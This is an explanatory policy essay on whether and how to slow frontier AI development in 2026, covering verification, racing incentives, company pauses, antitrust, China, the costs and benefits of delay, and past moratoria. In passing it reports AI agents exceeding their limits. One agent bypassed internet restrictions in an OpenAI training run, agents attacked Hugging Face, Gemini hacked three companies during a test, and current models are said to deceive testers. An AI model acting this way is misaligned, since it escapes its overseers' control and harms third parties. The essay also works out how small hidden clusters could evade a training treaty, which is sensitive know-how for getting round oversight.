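To protect confidential information, a government inspector could see everything but publish only whether the company had complied. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a similar approach, with six levels of confidentiality. Information about unreleased models is limited to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. IFP mentions a more ambitious option, in which a trusted AI system would read the sensitive records, answer a narrow question and then have its memory wiped. Both sides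 would first have to agree that the AI was trustworthy. The public would still have to trust the inspector under any of these arrangements, so the company should at least not choose or pay the inspector.

National security is a stronger objection. Armed forces use AI for classified work, and a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. An attacker might also be able to switch off chips that accept remote shutdown orders. In 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed building kill switches and backdoors into chips, and Chinese officials summoned the company over suspicions that its H20 chips already had them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that inspections could leak sensitive information. Governments could reduce the danger by using devices that report on chips but cannot control them, attached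 outside the chip so that both sides can build and examine them. But exempting military data centres would leave a large gap in any agreement.

Developers can also split a training run among small sites that exchange results less often than usual, so ordinary internet connections are enough. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents, using roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is well below the level the treaty bans but above the level at which it requires approval.

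In principle, 100 hidden clusters of 16 H100s could together complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, if splitting the work did not slow them down. Each cluster would be small enough to escape the treaty's inspection rule. Doing the work of a 100,000-chip data centre would take 6,250 such clusters, which someone would have to buy, power and staff without attracting attention. Scattered training therefore seriously threatens a strict worldwide limit on small runs, but it is much less useful to an American company trying to evade a rule about its largest runs.

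### Checks at home and between rivals

IFP thinks the United States could probably enforce limits on its own companies today without any new technology. A court can order a company to hand over its records, employees can testify, and executives who lie to investigators risk prison. California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general says were dozens of other failures of control. The lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, which voluntary evaluators cannot do. A cheating company would also have to deceive its bank, its power supplier and its chip seller, none of which has much reason to help.

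Most of these advantages disappear between rival countries. An American court cannot compel a Chinese company to produce its records, and the Chinese government might help the company forge them. China would have the same doubts about American companies. Each side would want evidence that the other could not fake. IFP expects that, until better tools exist, intelligence agencies will supply much of this evidence from satellites, informants, intercepted messages and records of chip sales.

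With today's methods, it is far easier to confirm that a known data centre is switched off than that it is running only permitted work. IFP therefore warns that, without better verification, an international agreement between rivals to pace AI could in practice become an agreement to pause it.

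## Would competing companies and countries slow down too?

Inspectors can enforce a slowdown only if somebody has agreed to one or a government has ordered it. Rivals may refuse to agree, or agree and then cheat, and much of the argument about pacing depends on how likely that is. A simple example shows what affects that likelihood. Two equally advanced AI companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives one company's payoff, in arbitrary units, under two assumptions.

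| Outcome for one company | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races while its rival slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both companies race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company earns one unit more by racing, whatever its rival does: 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. An agreement to slow down therefore needs a penalty for racing. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, the agreement deters racing only when *pF* exceeds 1. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 4, the most a company could earn by cheating.

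In the trust game, a company prefers to slow down if its rival does, so confidence that the rival will slow matters more than threats. If the company thinks its rival will slow with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 1 + 3*q* from slowing and 2 + *q* from racing, so it should slow when *q* is above one half. Two companies that both want to slow can still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

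### How danger changes the game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, as most commentators do. But a large enough shared danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into the trust game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a country racing to superintelligence runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that if either company races, both face that risk, and that a second racer adds nothing to it. If each company would lose more than about 6.7 units in a catastrophe, racing alone is worth less than the 3 units from slowing together, so a company whose rival slows should slow too. If the rival is already racing, however, the danger exists either way, and the company still gains a unit by racing too.

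Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the danger is so great that each country should pause whatever the other does, and cases in which the leader should pause but the country behind should race to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when the two countries are nearly level. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about which game the competition resembles, even if they agree on everything else.

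Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a similar result for companies that care only about profit. In their model, two companies choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the better AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Suppose full-speed development raises a company's profits at a rate of 40% a year and reduces its rival's at 20%, safety research moves at half of full speed, and the risk is the same however far ahead AI gets. For two companies that start level with safety research, the model then gives three results:

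- If the risk of disaster is below 10% a year, the companies cannot sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between 10% and 20%, both racing and moving at the speed of safety research are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.
- Above 20%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leading company gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

These growth rates are only an illustration. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If it ran at three quarters of full speed, they would be 5% and 10%. But if AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

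Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain, since a company that cheats can gain a lead before its rival notices. With the first set of figures, and future profits discounted at 25% a year, the slowdown could hold with new models hidden for up to about eight months if the risk were 11% a year, and up to about four years if it were 15%. These estimates are based on the assumption that hidden AI is harmless until its release, which was not true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

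Public statements are poor evidence of whether AI companies are in the prisoner's dilemma or the trust game, because a company in either would say that it wants everyone to slow down and would support a law that bound its rivals too. Better evidence would come from a company that knows its rivals have slowed and faces no penalty for racing. It would speed up in the prisoner's dilemma but stay slow in the trust game. A company in the trust game also has a reason to let outsiders verify its restraint, because that might persuade its rivals to slow, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma they would race anyway.

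### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI was the first company to slow down. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced it to pause model training, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

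On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The pause did not cover its less capable models. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

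Anthropic's first pause was narrower. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted outside tests of hacking skill and paused riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Anthropic announced the longer delay, moving the main training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also had three finished but unreleased models, so it could keep releasing new products during the delay.

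Meta delayed its Muse agent, but other releases went ahead. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Twelve days later Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. Epoch has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the successors to models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September.

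OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes stop on its own, at what OpenAI calls a "real competitive cost". But OpenAI paused after failures by its own models, and a company has good commercial reasons not to sell an agent that might break into other people's computers. The pauses do not show what OpenAI would do if its models behaved well and a rival had slowed down. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

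Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down, because no incident forced it and no rival had promised to match it, but the delay was small. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after it went public. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that a short delay is ruinous.

In February, however, Anthropic had withdrawn a much stronger commitment, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The pledge therefore no longer applied when competition was close, which is when a company is most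 tempted to skip safeguards.

Four months later, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in the trust game would say this, although saying it required no sacrifice. Anthropic also decided to let in outside evaluators before anyone else had agreed to, which is somewhat stronger evidence for the trust game. But no leading company has yet announced a slowdown because a rival slowed first. The closest case is Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators, which OpenAI has only partly kept.

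### What antitrust law allows

If companies are in the trust game, they could solve it by agreeing to slow down together, but that agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, regardless of the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

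Felstead applies this to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their plan, a company whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop working on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had fixed the problem. The legal risk depends on the version:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
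- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when they must pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, would also prove that an agreement existed. Even a court willing to weigh the agreement's benefits might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat a catastrophic risk to outsiders differently, but a company that relied on that possibility could face years of litigation and triple damages.

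In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver.

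In much of this disagreement about antitrust law, the two sides are talking about different activities. Official guidance has said since 2014 that companies can generally share technical information about cyber threats without antitrust trouble. American AI companies already work together to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 guidance does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Current and former officials who say that safety cooperation needs no exemption may be right about sharing a description of an attack, but that doesn't settle whether companies can legally agree to a six-month pause.

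Companies have two safer options. They can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though its answer would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Or each company can announce its own pause and see whether the others follow. The Supreme Court has said that companies in a concentrated market do not break the law merely by watching one another's prices and adjusting their own, and the same reasoning might apply to pauses. Separate announcements would suit companies in the trust game, but they would not stop a company from cheating.

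A law that required every frontier developer to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other. Antitrust therefore hinders private agreements but is a weak objection to the waiting periods or evidence gates that Congress might impose.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is a voluntary agreement, not a law, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its measures could bring problems to light sooner, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI. A voluntary accord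 also can't suspend the Sherman Act, so the companies would need something beyond it to agree lawfully on a joint slowdown.

### How far behind China is

Trump's main objection is that a slowdown would help China. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said in response to Amodei's essay. How much a slowdown would help China depends first on the size of the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at 4 to 8 months and IFP at about 8, while Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

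Townhall estimates that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. In September, the Chinese company Xiaomi said its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, but a gap in test scores is harder to convert into time. Scores for public models may also understate the American lead, since companies such as Anthropic have better models they have not released.

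How soon China would catch up depends on the size of the American lead and on how much Chinese developers copy American models and methods. Because they partly rely on copying, the AI Futures Project thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

Taken at face value, that estimate implies that Chinese companies would move at roughly half today's American speed if they had nothing new to copy. American companies could then slow to half speed and lose little ground, at least at first. But if Chinese companies could manage 80% of today's American speed without copying, they would close a six-month lead after 20 months of American development at half speed. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying, so it is unclear how strong the case for slowing alone is.

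The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out the spies of a major government. If they build a superhuman model at full speed and China steals it soon afterwards, they lose most of their lead. They might end up further ahead if they developed AI more slowly while improving security quickly. They could also speed up again if China were about to overtake them, but this would fail if China's important models were secret, because American companies wouldn't know they were about to be overtaken.

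The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, says a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It notes that the head of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after a public call for a ban. This objection is strong against an American halt of several years but much weaker against a single wait of 60 to 90 days.

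### Export controls and talks with Beijing

Amodei would keep export controls on advanced AI chips, which the United States has restricted since 2022, to make a slowdown safer. With fewer chips, Chinese companies can run fewer experiments and train smaller models, so they would take longer to exploit an American slowdown. But estimates indicate that chips are still being smuggled past the controls, which also don't stop developers from downloading open models. Nor do the controls slow American companies, so on their own they only widen the American lead.

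They also make cooperation harder. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September plan as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. Amodei was asking China to coordinate on safety while asking the United States to keep China behind. A government that worries about losing control of AI might accept those terms, but one that worries more about falling behind would see little reason to. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support for this concern, as it found that players who fell behind in a laboratory game made riskier choices.

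Loosening the controls might make a deal more attractive to China, but would also give it more chips to race with if the deal failed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, an American slowdown could help persuade China to slow down, although Chinese leaders might equally see it as a chance to catch up.

Relations improved somewhat after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in late September. The two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American statement called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the channel was for "SI incidents", while the Chinese statement used "AI" throughout. The difference mostly reflected Trump's preferred terminology. China's foreign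 ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the US and China could use the channel, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to share. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal whether the other was still training more powerful models.

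In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue had begun and the channel was being established. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared tests might eventually give both sides a common way to describe a dangerous model. But the announced terms include no limit on training, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the two governments can manage for now.

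## Would extra time reduce the risk, and what would it cost?

Even if every rival joined a slowdown, it would reduce the danger only if people used the time well. Amodei opposed slowing down in 2023 because, he writes, studying alignment in the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, though he doesn't estimate the size of the reduction.

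### What the time is for

With extra time, alignment researchers could study why current models deceive testers or attack targets that nobody gave them, and test training methods to prevent this. Security staff could protect model weights before a company has a model that a foreign spy agency would go to great lengths to steal. Evaluators could test each model for longer. Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how people should use AI, though it is hard to say when a society has deliberated enough.

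Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that the time needed depends heavily on who does the research. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so if the problem is hard and they have to solve it alone, they may need decades. AI models could do far more work in the same period, but only if the slowdown lets researchers run capable models on plenty of chips, which a complete shutdown would prevent.

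Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use the time to make some people more intelligent first, because they doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop them and the enhanced people would have to grow up and then do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer might be quicker with AI's help, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

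### How fast safety research improves

There is little direct evidence on whether extra time would reduce the risk. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. This supports Amodei's view that a month of safety research is worth more now than it was in 2023. But only two people took part, and the experiment covered one problem with a score to improve, while nobody has a comparable score for whether a superintelligence is secretly hostile.

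Stronger models might also make better subjects for safety research. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects moderate progress while researchers have only weaker predecessors to study. Once a system with general human-level ability exists, they could examine it directly and use it as an assistant. He expects progress to be very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and slower after that. This is plausible, but he assumes these rates rather than measuring them.

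Safety research needs compute as well as time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that at first gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the company moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly at the start, the risk falls to 51% without any delay in capabilities. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Over the 18 months, customers lose about two months' worth of services. Under the same limit on lost services, also slowing capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point, even with the best rule Gan tested.

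In this model, extra compute helps safety research much more than extra time does. However, Gan's result depends on how much safety knowledge comes from dedicated compute. If people learn a lot by watching models in use, slowing down becomes more valuable and extra compute less so. The source of the compute matters too. One leading company's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its computing costs go on something other than serving paying customers. For such a company, in the model, it is better to take some of the extra safety compute from capability research, which would slow that research down.

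Gan also distinguishes the risk of having a model in use from the risk of training a stronger one. A model in use could be misused or escape control in any given month, so this risk grows with the time spent at each level of capability. The risk from training a stronger model is the same whether the company takes one month or ten. Both risks could fall if people learn enough during the delay.

### A break-even rule

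A delay is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *V* > *c* × *T*

where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, *V* is the value at stake, *c* is the cost of each year of delay and *T* is its length in years.

Suppose we count only the 8 billion people alive today, that a catastrophe would kill them all, and that a safe superintelligence would prevent every death. About 60 million people die each year, so a two-year delay would lead to about 120 million preventable deaths, or 1.5% of everyone alive. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.5 percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of more than 0.15 points would be enough.

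Counting future generations makes *V* much larger, and today's deaths become a tiny part of it. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts this at roughly 0.1% a year, so a two-year delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by only 0.2 percentage points to make up for it. He concludes that a delay must lower the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to be worthwhile. He thinks this would be easy for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

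The gains will probably shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. Suppose the risk falls by a fixed fraction of its current level each year. Another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than the yearly loss from waiting. The table shows how many years of delay would be worthwhile at three levels of yearly loss, measured in percentage points of risk. The highest is Bostrom's assumption about an average person's yearly chance of dying, which Carlsmith considers too high.

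| Risk of catastrophe | Cost of 0.1 points a year | Cost of 0.75 points a year | Cost of 2.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 20%, falls by a tenth each year | 29 years | 10 years | None |
| Starts at 20%, falls by three tenths each year | 12 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Starts at 5%, falls by a tenth each year | 16 years | None | None |

The losses from waiting have the largest effect, and their size depends mostly on whether future generations count. Faster safety research can make a delay worthwhile where it otherwise would not be, but it can also shorten the delay needed, because researchers finish the most valuable work sooner.

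The starting risk limits how much any delay can achieve. In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation reduces the risk from 75% to about 40%, which would justify a year or two of delay at any cost in the table. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, no delay can reduce it by more than one percentage point. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would support it even at a 1% risk without asking how quickly the risk is falling. He also thinks waiting for a formal proof of safety would be a mistake, because the other dangers continue in the meantime.

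### Bostrom's short pause near the end

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, building it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below

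1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

People can also wait for safer technology, as a patient can wait for a better surgeon. When Bostrom adds this option to his model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero. He suggests moving quickly until the system is ready and then pausing for a few months to a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can learn the most from the system during that pause.

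The pause could be shorter or longer depending on the test results. In one version of his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. If the risk did not change between tests, a system with a 10% risk would pass five in a row 59% of the time, one with a 20% risk 33% of the time, and one with an 80% risk about once in 3,000 attempts. Such tests would catch the most dangerous systems but would often fail to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

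Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive today, and he left the interests of future generations for later work. He warns in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best date overall would depend on factors he did not consider. Even among people alive today, the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. The surgery comparison also obscures a problem of consent, because a patient risks only his own life, while an AI company would be risking everyone's.

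### Economic models of the best speed

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might be harmful. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one and can spread to every industry. A disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful, and some industries would then be unable to stop using it. The damage in those industries grows as the technology improves.

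In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is of the harmful kind. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and each industry using it then has a 50% chance of being stuck with it. An industry that adopts the technology at the start therefore faces a yearly risk of lasting damage of

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5%

Waiting reduces this risk because every year without a disaster is evidence that there won't be one. After 20 years without one, the 20% falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. It makes sense for the least vulnerable industries to adopt first and for others to follow as confidence grows.

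Oddly, faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If damage starts at *D* a year and grows at rate *g*, and people discount the future at rate *ρ*, its total present value is

*D* / (*ρ* − *g*)

With a discount rate of 4%, the total discounted cost of lasting damage is about 71 times its first year's cost if growth is 2.6%, and 500 times if growth is 3.8%. The benefits of a safe technology grow in the same way, but most lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. In the example, the best time to reach full adoption is after about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), specifies that higher growth favors later adoption when the damage is large.

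Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports caution about irreversible uses of AI, but it is a weaker argument for slowing research because it deals with adoption, which IFP wants to speed up. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, faster adoption is generally better, according to Gan's summary of a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans. Years of safe experience with one AI model are also much weaker evidence about the safety of a successor with new abilities.

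The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his *The AI Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly people lose interest in extra money. A simple calculation shows why. Let *x* be income as a multiple of today's, and compare two ways of valuing a year of life:

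- 6 + ln *x*, which keeps rising without limit as people get richer;
- 7 − 1/*x*, which can never exceed 7.

Both give a value of 6 today. If AI made everyone ten times as rich, someone with the first set of values should accept up to a 28% risk of extinction, and someone with the second up to 13%. If it made them a hundred times as rich, the limits would be 43% and 14%. The second limit barely rises because that person has little use for the additional wealth.

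Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money does. When Jones allows AI to reduce death rates as well, the acceptable risk rises greatly. He and Bostrom therefore both find that medical benefits are a stronger reason to hurry than economic ones. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes the harm of delaying cures seriously but still wants to slow down.

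### What builds up during a pause

Suppose governments banned the training of more capable models for two years but let companies keep buying chips and running small experiments. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so it would have 16 times as much when the ban ended. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which would make each chip eight times as useful after two years. The company could then train a model with the equivalent of 128 times as much compute as before the ban.

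This is an overhang. The figure of 128 is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train on them, and would find fewer improvements without large experiments. Engineers would also get no practice with bigger training runs, and nobody would learn how the missing generations of models behaved, so safety researchers would then face a much larger jump than usual.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later only under two conditions. The limit must end or fail suddenly, and developers must be able to return to roughly where they would have been without it. A cap that rises slowly avoids the first condition, provided governments actually keep to the schedule. The likely effects of four kinds of slowdown are:

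| Form of slowdown | Chips | Algorithms | Data | Likely jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Pile up or serve customers | Improve through small experiments | Companies can stockpile it | Large, if the ban ends suddenly |
| Cap on research compute | Mostly serve customers | Improve more slowly | Builds up, unless companies may not train on it | Large if the cap disappears, small if it rises slowly |
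| Waiting period for new models | Stay in use | Improve with help from older models | Stays in use | Small, because little lies idle |
| Ban on new data centres | Limited by existing sites | Keep improving | Keeps growing | Limited at first by the time it takes to build |

The AI Futures Project worries most about a long international agreement, because countries could accumulate huge numbers of chips that they were not using to develop AI. The group warns that these chips could fuel extremely fast progress if the agreement collapsed. It has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of an international deal, but considers it less important for a domestic slowdown.

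Limits on compute might also push companies to find more efficient methods. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* argues that some of these methods would work at larger scale, so models could be more capable once the limits were lifted. The post casts doubt on this, noting that companies already have good reasons to improve their algorithms.

Evidence from other industries is sparse. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for cases of overhang, in which a technology jumped ahead after a pause, and finds none. Figures on navy sizes between the world wars, cited in a discussion of the post, seem to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The scarcity of examples makes a large jump after an AI pause less likely, but few of those technologies depended on an input that improved as quickly as AI chips.

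### When time is worth most

Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a slowdown would be the most useful for alignment, because researchers would start with the easiest valuable work. A slowdown may not last longer than that, because governments can watch data centres but secret work on algorithms is much harder to detect. At the rate of algorithmic improvement he cites, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

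Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both place the greatest value on time late in development, so even if a delay is worthwhile, it need not start immediately. In Gan's model, it is better to spend extra compute on safety early, because knowledge gained at the start protects people at every later stage. These recommendations are compatible, since companies could increase safety research now and save most of the delay for later.

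Saving the delay for later is risky because the world may be less safe by then. If widely available AI made biological attacks easier, each month of delay would carry more risk than it does today. Carlsmith mentions this as an argument for pausing earlier. A late pause also depends on companies and governments stopping when they have the most to gain by continuing.

Restraint also carries political risks that the break-even rule leaves out. Carlsmith is fairly unworried about domestic regulation, because a government can regulate AI without building it, just as it approves aircraft without building them. He worries more about international limits, which might lead countries to merge their AI projects or rely on one military power to enforce the rules. Although researchers rarely lose technical knowledge during a pause, more time would not necessarily reduce this political danger, because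 a government or company could use those years to gain more power.

International approval could also expose companies' secrets. To show that its next model was safe, an American company might have to reveal its methods to a body with Chinese staff. If those methods leaked, they would help secret projects and shorten the time the slowdown could last. Carlsmith knows of no good solution, though AI systems might eventually check the evidence without passing it on.

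He still wants governments to prepare to restrain AI, and thinks a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile if they could arrange it well. But he prefers a series of decisions to one long pause. At each new level of capability, regulators would weigh the safety gained by waiting against the other risks. If unapproved projects were catching up, regulators might have to let a careful developer continue on weaker evidence of safety than they would otherwise accept.

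## What past moratoria and bans achieved

Scientists and governments have held back dangerous technologies, sometimes for decades. That alone is weak evidence that they could hold back AI, because people can easily give up something they do not much want. To learn from the past cases, we need to know how many people could have carried on, what they stood to gain, whether anyone would have noticed them doing so, and why the restraint ended.

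### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she mentioned this at a summer course in 1971, her instructor warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and she gave up the experiment.

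In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new kinds of drug resistance, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. The pause lasted seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these measures into guidelines in 1976.

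*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016), which compares 12 moratoria, reports that every researcher, including those who thought it unnecessary, observed the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and scientists who ignored the pause would have angered colleagues whose good opinion they needed. Complying also served their own interests, since looking careless might have brought stricter rules from Congress. Most private companies later followed the NIH guidelines, which did not bind them, for the same reason.

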